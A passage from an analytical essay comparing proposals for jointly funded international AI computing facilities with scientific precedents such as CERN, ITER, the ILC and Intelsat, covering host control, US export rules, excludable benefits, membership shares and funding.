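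The plan's supporters do not want to spread the machines much more thinly. The EU already backs a network of smaller centres called AI Factories, and Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, argue that this network lacks the scale and concentration needed for frontier models.

The AI Factories also show that sites can be poorly placed when there are enough of them to share out. *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals* (2025), by CEPS, another Brussels think tank, compared their locations with data on patents, scientific publications, start-up investment, job advertisements and electricity prices. Most were outside Europe's leading AI centres, and they did not take advantage of the best energy conditions. CEPS's *The EU's sovereign AI plans* accepted that distance from talent is less serious because researchers can use the machines remotely. Expensive electricity is harder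 to work around. CEPS did not establish why the sites were chosen, but when a facility can be divided, governments can place its parts according to membership instead of cost.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives more attention to what hosts might do with the machines. His "Intelsat for AGI" plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the computing power would be in the United States, partly because the plan needs American support and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there. The rest would be in other founding countries.

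MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the data centres once the project had built AGI. He proposes two safeguards. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The model's weights (its parameters) would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

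The host's physical possession of the site weakens both safeguards. A host government planning to seize a data centre could have its own engineers disable the kill switch first. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive fresh authorisation, which would be harder to get around. The switch also creates a new danger, because if any one leader could use it, that leader might halt a training run worth billions of dollars over a trade dispute. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce that danger, but they might then act too late.

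Dividing the weights works best for a finished model in storage. During training, the chips in the host's building need the weights in usable form. Encryption built into the chips could hide the weights from the operators, but it would have to withstand attacks by a state with unlimited physical access. MacAskill himself adds the condition "if technically feasible".

### What a host or a chip supplier could do

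A government has much less reason to seize a collider than an AI facility. It would gain little by taking over the ILC, because it would already own the tunnel and physicists would publish the data anyway. ITER's agreement gives its host some power, since the reactor must obey French law on nuclear safety and licensing, and decisions about compliance need the EU's consent as host party. France could use that power to delay ITER, but it would gain little by doing so. The host of an AI facility could use the seized machines the same day, and could copy a trained model and use it elsewhere.

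Foreign suppliers can delay a scientific project too. ITER's members divided the reactor's components into about 90 packages and assigned them among themselves, so a member that failed to deliver could delay the whole project. But a magnet that has arrived in France stays there, and several countries have firms that could make a replacement. A shared AI facility would need new chips every few years, mostly from American designers, and the US government can forbid their sale abroad.

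The United States has extended that control from the chips to their users. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. For a shared AI facility outside the United States, such a rule would limit which users the members could admit. MacAskill, for example, proposes inviting China and large companies to join as non-founding members. A data centre in Germany or Japan that served Chinese firms on a large scale could need American permission.

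The US government can also restrict access to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the government's wider handling of new models as a licensing system in practice. Anthropic is a private American company, and an international organisation founded by treaty might have more protection. ITER's staff and organisation, for instance, have legal immunities in the member states. But a shared facility in the United States would be exposed to the same kind of order unless its treaty explicitly ruled it out. Under an order like the one in June, its members might have lost access for nineteen days to a model they had paid for.

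### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States have already had to settle such questions for a cross-border site. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, they announced a campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with an initial 200 megawatts planned for 2026. The campus is a commercial venture between the two countries' companies, not a shared AI facility, but its builders faced the same questions about power, permits, trust and licences.

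Abu Dhabi had an advantage in power and permits. The emirate had land and could supply nuclear, solar and gas power, and G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser, so domestic approval was unlikely to be an obstacle. In the United States, requests to connect sites of 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI.

Trust was the harder problem, because G42 had worked with Chinese technology companies. Before Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in it in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The 2025 agreement also put American companies in charge of operating the data centres. This gave the United States some control over machines abroad, though the UAE would still hold the buildings and the power supply.

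Export licences determined how fast the project could move. The United States had required them for advanced chips sent to the UAE since 2023, and it did not approve substantial exports until months after the project was announced. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is roughly 2% of what the full campus could power, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 3.7 million chips for 10 gigawatts. American companies there could obtain chips under their own licences.

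The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In the ITER settlement, Europe paid for research in Japan because Japan had given up its bid to host the reactor. The UAE, as host, agreed to pay for facilities in the United States, which supplied the chips, because the United States could have stopped the campus.

The UAE got the site by offering power and land, but only on terms that satisfied Washington. In 2025, close American allies such as Germany and Japan could import the same chips without individual licences. A shared AI facility in one of those countries would start from a better position than Abu Dhabi did, but it would still depend on the United States keeping that exemption each time the members replaced their chips.

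## What paying members get in return

Most members of a shared facility would not host it, so they would need a reason to pay other than local jobs and buildings. A collider gives them knowledge, which its physicists publish for everyone. An AI facility would produce computing time and trained models, which its owners could sell, license or keep to themselves. Economists call a benefit excludable if the provider can withhold it from those who did not pay, like a cinema seat but unlike the light of a street lamp.

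### Published results and withheld models

If the ILC ever measures the Higgs boson, physicists in countries that paid nothing will read the same papers as physicists in Japan. Only the paying countries would get contracts for their companies, training for their scientists and some standing in the field. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European AI laboratory confederation Cairne, count the training among the reasons for CERN's success. Researchers from the member states work there and then take what they learn back to universities and companies at home. But a government that mainly wants trained scientists or orders for its industry can get them more cheaply in other ways.

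Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries consider building a laboratory that costs 10 billion dollars, and that its results are worth 1.5 billion to each of them. If all ten pay equally, each pays 1 billion and gains a net 0.5 billion. If one leaves and the others still build the laboratory, those nine pay 1.11 billion each, and the one that left gains the full 1.5 billion. Paying remains worthwhile as long as at least seven countries pay, so each country has a reason to hope to be one of the three that stay out. If the laboratory could withhold its results from countries that didn't pay, they would gain nothing by staying out.

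The owner of a trained AI model can withhold it, much as a laboratory can withhold its results. The owner can give members time on the chips or access to the finished model through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the owner's machines. The owner can cut off either at any moment. Once a government has a copy of the model's weights, however, nobody can take it back. Members could also share the profits from selling access to others.

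Whoever can keep non-payers from using a model can also cut off members who paid for it. The US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw two models applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Even so, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

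The government lifted the order when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. The safeguards are a simpler explanation, but comparable models can also weaken the incentive to join a shared facility. If a country in the example can rent a nearly equal model from a company for 0.7 billion dollars, it gains 0.8 billion without joining, compared with 0.5 billion if it pays its share.

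### Intelsat, which had a service to sell

Intelsat, the organisation behind the first global satellite network, is the closest precedent for governments jointly building a strategic technology that earned money. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) and recommend it as a model for AI. They concentrate on its early years, when it was most successful.

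Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One of their answers was a global system of communications satellites, a field in which the United States was ahead. The government hoped that connecting developing countries would keep them out of the Soviet camp. It also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T, whose own planned system would mainly have served rich countries.

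In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the system with other nations. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, concluded that their technology was not good enough, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 they signed interim agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia.

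The members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received the satellite service, a financial return on their capital, free access to the technical information, and the right to own and run their own ground stations. Their companies also received contracts in proportion to the members' investment, but only if the companies' price and quality were competitive. ITER's members, by contrast, divided the work through political negotiations.

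Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the members at first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if the United States and those three countries agreed. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

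Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, and by 1969 its network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small.

The Europeans had accepted the 1964 terms on condition that the members would renegotiate them. Everybody expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. Intelsat later faced competition from domestic satellites, then regional ones, and finally fibre-optic cables.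 In 2001 it became a private company, largely because the developed countries no longer supported it as a public one.

Intelsat avoided some obstacles that an AI project would face. The United States could launch satellites alone, but it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations, and imposing a network on them would have spoiled the propaganda victory it wanted. But a government can use a trained AI model at home without anyone else's consent. Armed forces set up separate satellite systems for their secret traffic, whereas a bank and an army could use the same AI model. Governments had also paid for much of the satellite research and controlled every launcher, while private companies own most AI chips.

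MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge these differences and suggest limiting full membership to close allies to make sharing safer. They also point out that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because the Netherlands and Taiwan are essential to the chip industry. Allies therefore have a reason to hold out for better terms. Forethought notes that Intelsat's negotiators moved quickly partly because the Europeans had little bargaining power.

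### The European proposal

The Centre for Future Generations wants 30 to 35 billion euros over three years for its "CERN for AI". Its itemised estimate of 31.5 billion includes 13 billion for chips, 5 billion for the networks that connect them, 6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure, 4.5 billion to employ 3,000 people, and 2.5 billion for energy and operations. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has about 95 billion for seven years, so the new institute would cost at least three-quarters as much per year.

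The Centre for Future Generations considers it unrealistic to find such a sum by moving money within the EU budget. One option is common borrowing by the member states, as in the pandemic, but the institute would then have to be able to pay for itself, so the financing plan includes income from products it can withhold. The Centre suggests a shareholder system that would favour small countries while encouraging large ones to invest more. Members could put the income into further research or use it to reduce taxes.

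Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the EU, the member governments and selected companies commit most of the money in advance, but they don't specify how much each would pay. Countries that hosted a hub might pay more, for instance by financing their own infrastructure. If the hosts paid for all the buildings and cooling, they would cover about 27% of construction costs, which up to six countries could share.

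Private partners and governments would receive different benefits. Data centre companies could hope for long-term contracts, and chip or pharmaceutical companies might pay to use secure computers. A company that funded a particular research programme could get part of the intellectual property. Later income would come from licensing models to trusted companies and renting out spare chips.

Membership would have two tiers. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and receive votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would get cloud-based products and the less sensitive research. At first, the full members would be EU and associated European countries, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Major decisions could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders. The institute could suspend a member's votes or expel it for passing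 on technology.

Petropoulos and colleagues want the EU to set the institute up as a joint undertaking, the legal form of EuroHPC JU. Such a body can accept public and private money and can distribute profits to its members if its governing board agrees. They expect an intergovernmental organisation like CERN to take too long to set up, whereas EuroHPC JU was operating ten months after it was proposed.

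Hoos and Irgens argue that CERN succeeded because of an international treaty, independence from both industry and the European Commission, and purely public funding, which protects decisions from private interests. They are criticising the Commission for repeatedly comparing its gigafactories to CERN, but a joint undertaking with corporate investors would not meet their criteria either. The Centre concedes that companies might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and proposes screening, guardrails and public control in response. Without private money, the governments would have to provide the full 30 billion.

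Selling access also conflicts with the way CERN trains people. To keep its best models exclusive, the institute would have to control who could reach the weights, test the integrity of its staff and watch for insiders working for someone else. Hoos and Irgens value CERN because researchers go home with what they learned there. The institute could allow this in its open research, as the Centre proposes, but not in its secured research, which would produce most of what members paid extra for.

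Governments have so far launched something much smaller than the Centre. In early December 2026 seven European countries announced the European Future AI Lab, a non-profit that will work on frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over 1 billion euros, roughly 3% of what the Centre asked for, and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private pledges of 800 million over five years, alongside public computing time. The governments are contributing largely in kind, from machines they already support. A non-profit cannot pay them dividends, so their return would have to be research, models and less reliance on American and Chinese providers.

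### The American-led proposals

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most specific about shares. In his plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founding members 15% between them. Governments and companies that joined later could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among them and half by population.

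Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If the countries in good standing paid nothing for their equity, the United States would provide about 58% of the money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. With that split, a trillion-dollar project would need about $580 billion from the United States and an average of $21 billion from each of the other founders. That average is about five times what Japan would have paid to host the ILC.

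The plan keeps the American majority of 1964 and adds a stricter rule against rivals.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| What votes depend on | Use of the system | Use of the system | Investment |
| Who manages or develops the technology | COMSAT | Intelsat, after a transition | AI companies under contract |
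| Separate systems | Forbidden | Possible after a set procedure | No training above 10²⁷ operations without approval |

The threshold in the last row is the number of individual calculations in a training run, and is about fifty times the number used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Members would receive influence over the project, the right to buy frontier chips, and a share of the profits in proportion to their investment. Countries in good standing would get some of the profits, restricted API access, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI against their sovereignty. All other countries would lose access to AI-related trade.

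A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes. How much that rule would restrain the United States depends on which shares count. If all the equity counted, it would need nearly all of the other founders' 15%. If only the founders' shares counted, it would hold 52 of 67, or 78%, and could pass any decision alone. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's note omits this condition, although the smaller founders would depend on it.

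In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a looser partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI and chip companies. The allies and companies would share the costs, in proportions that Belfield leaves open. Governments would probably borrow their contributions, and several treasuries together might borrow more cheaply than one treasury making a very large bet alone. The US government would make the decisions. The others could object or withdraw, but not vote.

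Belfield compares an international AI partnership to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allied countries joined that programme in three tiers, which determined what they paid, how much technology they received, whether their companies could bid for work, and how early they got the aircraft. Users in every country in the AI partnership could access the finished model through a central API. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. These licensees could also receive the project's older chips when it bought new ones.

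The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and its members would decide on each larger cluster after seeing how the previous one had performed, so an ally would risk one stage's payment at a time instead of the whole sum. Belfield ranks an allied project above a private or a national one on legitimacy and safety but last on feasibility. The F-35, which was also a joint project among allies, is notorious for its delays and cost overruns.

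### Shares in companies instead of a shared facility

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative in which governments would not need to build anything together. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them in return for profits and some influence. Each investor would choose how many shares to buy, perhaps with a limit of 20% of a company for any one country. Shares could carry different numbers of votes, and those with the most votes could be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI.

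Bostrom argues that shares offer better protection than a treaty. In American courts a later act of Congress overrides a treaty, while the US constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, for property it takes. His main example of a broken promise comes from the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology its scientists had helped to develop.

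The protection covers the investor's money but does little to secure access to the models. Bostrom accepts that the host government could still restrict exports. The June order did not take anybody's shares, but foreign customers still lost access to the models. Bostrom also concedes that the host would collect most of the tax on a company's profits, which gives other countries a reason to prefer an organisation like Intelsat.

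In the online discussion of the paper, a reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic also objected that it was unfair to legitimise a windfall for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Someone replied in favour of respecting investments made under the existing rules, and suggested that governments could tax extremely large gains more heavily. This dispute over who deserves the profits would arise less with a publicly owned facility.

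A shared facility has to improve on Bostrom's model. A government that only wants part of the profits from AI can buy shares in companies today, without a treaty, a site or a host. The facility has to offer what shares do not, mainly assured access to the AI models and some control over their use.

### How a valuable product could help or hinder a deal

The hopeful argument holds that an excludable product would get governments past the stall:

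1. Governments hold back from shared facilities partly because they can enjoy the results without paying.
2. The owners of an AI facility could withhold its models and computing time from governments that did not pay.
3. Those governments could not easily get a comparable model elsewhere.
4. Governments that did pay could rely on getting what the others had promised them.
5. So more governments would pay for an AI facility than for a collider.

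History only partly supports the claim that free results discourage countries from contributing. Other countries had little reason to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider when their physicists could expect to use it anyway. But France, Germany and Britain did not cite free results when they explained their reluctance to fund the ILC. Withholding the Higgs data would probably not have persuaded them to contribute, because they did not value the data highly enough.

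AI models are in far greater demand, so the argument depends more on whether governments could get them elsewhere. MacAskill answers that the limit on outside training would leave no legal competitor at the frontier. Bostrom replies that neither a CERN-style project nor an Intelsat-style one would stop rival projects by itself. Stopping them would take a binding agreement among all the states capable of running them, and he doubts that those states have the will to make one. If they did, he adds, they might accept the same restraint in favour of a private company.

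The Centre for Future Generations argues instead that Europe could lose access to foreign models altogether. The June order has made this 2024 warning more credible. On this view, members are buying insurance against that loss, and would pay for a somewhat weaker model if nobody in Washington could turn it off. But a facility in the United States could not provide that insurance. Belfield expects the partnership's clusters to be there, and half of MacAskill's would be there too.

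Whether members could rely on a promise of access depends on what they could do if the host broke it. MacAskill proposes giving them kill switches and divided weights, and the allies in Belfield's proposal could stop paying. Members' threat to leave is strongest before a training run, when the project needs their money, and weakest once the model exists. Britain was in the weak position in 1946. Paying in stages helps as long as the host values the next model more than exclusive control of the current one.

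The pessimistic argument starts from the same product:

1. A model that its owner can withhold is worth more to a government that controls it alone.
2. At least one government could afford to build such a model without partners.
3. What it would gain from sole control exceeds what partners could contribute.
4. So that government would build alone, and the shared facility would lose its richest potential member.

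The United States had the money and technology to build Intelsat alone but still chose partners, because foreign cooperation was one of its aims. MacAskill lists reasons it might do so again for AI, including shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. Belfield thinks such threats give them some leverage, but notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

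The value of sole control depends on what American leaders expect from AI. MacAskill argues that sharing the costs will appeal to them if they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. If they expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, the allies' threats become more believable, because countries facing a total loss of power would take greater risks. MacAskill considers an international project more likely in this second case. But the United States would then also gain most from keeping the model to itself, and saving half the cost would matter least. His case therefore depends on the allies' threats growing faster than the value of sole control, and he gives little evidence that they would.

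A valuable product also gives the members something to fight over. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the enormous benefits to make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth accepting. This is plausible for profits and computing time, which members can divide as finely as they like, but less so for military strength, where each government cares how it compares with the others. Bostrom observes that many actors want relative advantages like this, and no increase in the total can satisfy them all. The two years of argument over ITER concerned contracts and posts, which the parties could at least trade.

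Intelsat's members postponed the hardest part of their quarrel by signing interim terms in 1964. MacAskill's draft treaty would do the same, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Europeans in Intelsat accepted a weak position because they expected to be stronger when negotiations reopened. The United States' partners in an AGI project might well be weaker when theirs reopened, because the United States would by then have helped to build the most valuable technology in the world, with half the computing power on its own soil. They would have reason to demand their final terms before paying anything.

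## Rival projects and the cost of waiting

Partners can demand final terms before paying only if they have an acceptable alternative to the project. A government's outside option is what it can do instead of joining a shared project, such as building alone, joining a rival project or renting what it needs. European governments that hesitated over the ILC had a good outside option in CERN and lost little by waiting. A state considering a shared AI facility has more alternatives, but it would lose much more from years of negotiation.

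### How a rival collider weakened the case for the ILC

In the earlier model of the waiting game, the collider cost 8 and was worth 5 to each side, so a deal produced a joint gain of 2. If the partners expect to gain 1.5 from a rival machine, they will pay at most 3.5 towards Japan's collider, which leaves Japan to pay at least 4.5 for a gain of at most 0.5. If Japan could also gain 1 by joining the rival, no deal is possible, because the two sides together want a gain of at least 2.5 and the collider produces only 2. An uncertain rival can have the same effect, since an even chance of gaining 3 is worth 1.5 to a government that is indifferent to risk.

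CERN began studying the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring of 80 to 100 kilometres, in 2014 and started a feasibility study after the European strategy of 2020. The first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons and positrons and measure the Higgs boson, as the ILC would.

Japan's ILC Advisory Panel's *Summary of Discussions on Issues Relating to the International Linear Collider* (2022) lists as an open question whether Japan would gain more from hosting the ILC than from taking part in CERN's FCC. One panel member thought that the world had room for only one facility of this size. The French research ministry had told Japan that governments needed to discuss the competing proposals together. The panel asked physicists to reconsider the ILC in light of CERN's study, and to work out how the world could build a single "Higgs factory" before developing the field further. France, Germany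 and Britain were revising their research roadmaps at the time, and the panel saw no prospect that the ILC would appear in them.

So Japan had an alternative too. It could contribute to a European collider for much less than half the cost, and its physicists would still get their measurements.

The FCC can't explain the whole stall, because Japan's scientific advisers were already urging caution in 2013, before CERN began studying it. The European governments also gave Japan other reasons for their reluctance. The FCC probably made existing hesitation easier to defend.

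### What CERN has that a new coalition would lack

CERN's plan was a more credible alternative than one from a new group of governments would have been, because CERN already had a treaty, a site and an income. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts CERN's seat in Geneva and lets members move it only by a two-thirds majority, and only to the site of another CERN laboratory. Each member has one vote, whatever it pays, and two-thirds of members must approve a new programme, such as a large accelerator. All members pay towards construction and running costs, on a scale that they reset every three years according to each country's recent net national income.

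CERN's 25 member states owe it 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, about 1.5 billion dollars, according to CERN. Germany pays the most, at 20.4%, followed by Britain at 15.1%. The two host states, France and Switzerland, pay 13.0% and 3.8%. Their combined 16.7% is a third of the share that other countries expected from Japan. It reflects the size of their economies rather than the location of the machines. A government can therefore work out what it would owe for a collider at CERN without first settling who hosts it.

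CERN's members also commit themselves some years ahead. Each year they set the next year's budget, make firm estimates for the following two years and provisional ones for the two after that (Lebrun and Taylor, 2017, *Managing the Laboratory and Large Projects*). CERN can therefore sign contracts for a machine that takes a decade to build without asking each parliament for a new decision every year.

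CERN paid for most of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) this way, and the arrangement survived a crisis. In autumn 2001 CERN revealed that the cost had risen by 850 million francs, from an original 2.6 billion. Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002) describes the management's plan to save about 500 million over eight years by running an older accelerator for fewer hours and cutting fellowships, industrial contracts and research on new accelerators. CERN would cover the rest by finishing its payments in 2010 instead of 2008. Switzerland advanced 90 million francs from its future dues, but no other member had offered help by then. CERN also borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank, according to Physics World.

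A coalition formed to build a single machine could not have done this, because it would have had no other programmes to cut and no future dues to borrow against. It would have had to ask every government for more money, as the managers of the Superconducting Super Collider had to ask Congress. The rescue was still painful, and some 1,200 CERN staff demonstrated against it. One theorist warned against turning a successful laboratory into "a mere accelerator-building company".

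Collaborating laboratories gave the LHC useful but limited help, supplying about 15% of the value of its machine hardware by Lebrun and Taylor's estimate. The next machine would cost much more, and Lebrun and Taylor thought it would almost certainly need money from around the world.

The LHC also benefited when a rival, the Super Collider, was cancelled. AIP's oral history *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*, named for CERN's director-general when the LHC was approved, covers how the Super Collider and then its cancellation influenced CERN's preparations. Without a rival machine to wait for, other countries probably found CERN's offer harder to refuse.

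Seifert, a blogger who supports a "CERN for AI", estimates that founding CERN took almost four and a half years, from the public proposal in December 1949 to the last founding member's ratification. His history is informal, but the convention's own dates give a similar figure. An AI coalition inside the EU could move faster by using existing European law, as EuroHPC JU did, but that option would not be open to one spanning several continents.

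### The FCC-ee still needs several billion francs

On 22 May 2026 in Budapest, CERN's council made the FCC-ee its preferred next flagship project (CERN Courier, *CERN Council updates the European Strategy*, 2026). The council has not approved construction. It asked CERN's management to find a workable funding plan so that it could decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026). The ring would be 91 kilometres long, more than three times the length of the LHC. Construction could begin in the early 2030s and the first collisions could come around 2045.

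Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost of the Future Circular Collider (FCC) at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, about 19 billion dollars and more than twice the estimate for the ILC. A CERN brochure says the regular budget would cover most of it. According to *Impressions from the FCC Week* (Guimarães da Costa, 2026), CERN needs 4 to 5 billion francs from elsewhere, between a quarter and a third of the total. Paying the rest from the regular budget over fifteen years would take about 0.7 billion francs a year, nearly 60% of members' current dues. That would presumably squeeze CERN's other science, as the LHC did.

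Two sums could help cover the missing 4 to 5 billion francs. Private donors have pledged 860 million euros. heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) names the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, and the businessmen Xavier Niel and John Elkann. The draft EU budget for 2028 to 2034 also contains 3 billion euros for the FCC, one of its 11 proposed "Moonshot" projects, according to AlphaGalileo's *Private donors pledge 860 million euros for CERN's Future Circular Collider*. Together they come to about 3.7 billion francs, close to the lower estimate of the shortfall. Without the EU money, 3.2 to 4.2 billion francs would still be missing.

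The second phase of the EU's AI gigafactories depends on the same budget and could need up to 4 billion euros, so the collider and the computing centres may compete for money in the same negotiation.

WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has questioned whether the project is affordable. Karl Jakobs, who led the drafting of the strategy, told Physics Today that rising defence spending might leave many members too stretched to pay more. CERN also needs local consent, even though its site is fixed. WRS's *New CERN collider still under consideration* reports that French communes near Geneva have asked for protection of natural resources and a seat in the project's governance before they agree. To prepare for such difficulties, the Swiss parliament gave the federal government the power in 2024 to approve construction of CERN's strategic projects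 (E2's *CERN’s new Director-General visits Bern* (2026)).

If the full FCC-ee cannot be funded, the physicists' second choice is a reduced version that would cost about 15% less. They would turn to other machines, including linear colliders, only if they could not afford that either. China has a design for a similar ring, but its government left it out of the plan for 2026 to 2030. Chinese physicists now hope to join the FCC-ee, and will try again for their own machine if CERN has not approved the FCC-ee by 2029.

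CERN's treaty and dues therefore make the FCC-ee easier to fund, but its members still have to find up to a third of the money, whereas Japan had to negotiate all of the ILC's funding. The FCC-ee is also an obstacle for the ILC even though it is not funded, because any government that Japan approaches before 2028 can reasonably reply that it wants to wait for CERN's decision.

### What the richest states and companies can build alone

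Nobody wanted to build a collider for profit, so the alternatives to the ILC were other public projects. In AI, private companies are already building on a scale that no proposal for a shared facility approaches. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put expected spending in 2026 at about 745 billion dollars. Fortune's October figures for the four largest spenders agree closely. Amazon planned about 220 billion dollars of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion.

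| Project | Cost (billion dollars) | Days of the companies' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Lab, initial funding | 1.2 | Less than 1 |
| ILC | 8.3 | 4 |
| EU gigafactories, maximum public funding | 12 | 6 |
| FCC-ee | 19 | 9 |
| "CERN for AI", Centre for Future Generations | 37 | 18 |
| Largest training run by 2030, as MacAskill expects | 1,000 | 490 |

The table converts euros at $1.19 each, the rate implied by the FCC-ee's price in both currencies. The comparison overstates the companies' advantage, because their spending covers hundreds of sites, many of which serve customers instead of training models. Even so, Amazon alone would spend the equivalent of the "CERN for AI" project's three-year budget in two months.

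The companies have also committed themselves far beyond this year. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of the future obligations of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report of the same count, divides it into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. The total includes spending unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer devices and some payments for licensed content.

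Alphabet's spending commitments came to 902 billion dollars in the middle of 2026 and Meta's to almost 700 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. By late October they had risen to over 1 trillion and over 800 billion. Each company had added roughly 100 billion dollars in about three months, nearly three times the budget of the "CERN for AI".

The US government's best alternative to a shared project therefore costs it little. It doesn't have to build a national facility with public money, because American companies are already building them, and the export order of June 2026 showed that it can control who uses their models. A shared project would have to offer Washington something it doesn't get from these companies, such as allied money, loyalty or supplies. The companies would also need a reason to join, since they would be giving up a lead over their competitors in return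 for a partnership with governments.

This option may weaken, because Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and Oracle does not expect to return to positive cash flow until 2028. If investors lost patience, the companies might welcome public partners, and governments could buy chips and half-built sites at a discount. A shared facility might then be easier to found than during the boom, though politicians might doubt its value.

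### What a middle-sized state can do instead

A country such as Norway, Canada or Portugal can't match these sums, but it can rent computing power. At 2.50 dollars an hour for one Nvidia H100 chip, a typical price in 2025, renting 10,000 of them for a year would cost about 220 million dollars. That much computing power would be plenty for the country's universities and public agencies, and enough to adapt existing models to its language and laws. The government could also stop after a year, whereas a member of a collider project that did so would be abandoning a half-built machine.

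Renting becomes less attractive for larger projects. MacAskill's plan would cost each of the smaller founding members an average of 21 billion dollars. At the price above, that would rent about 960,000 H100s for a year, more than the seven EU gigafactories would have combined. A single country probably could not find that many chips to rent, because the largest companies reserve capacity years ahead. Renting from an American company also gives no protection against an order like the June 2026 one.

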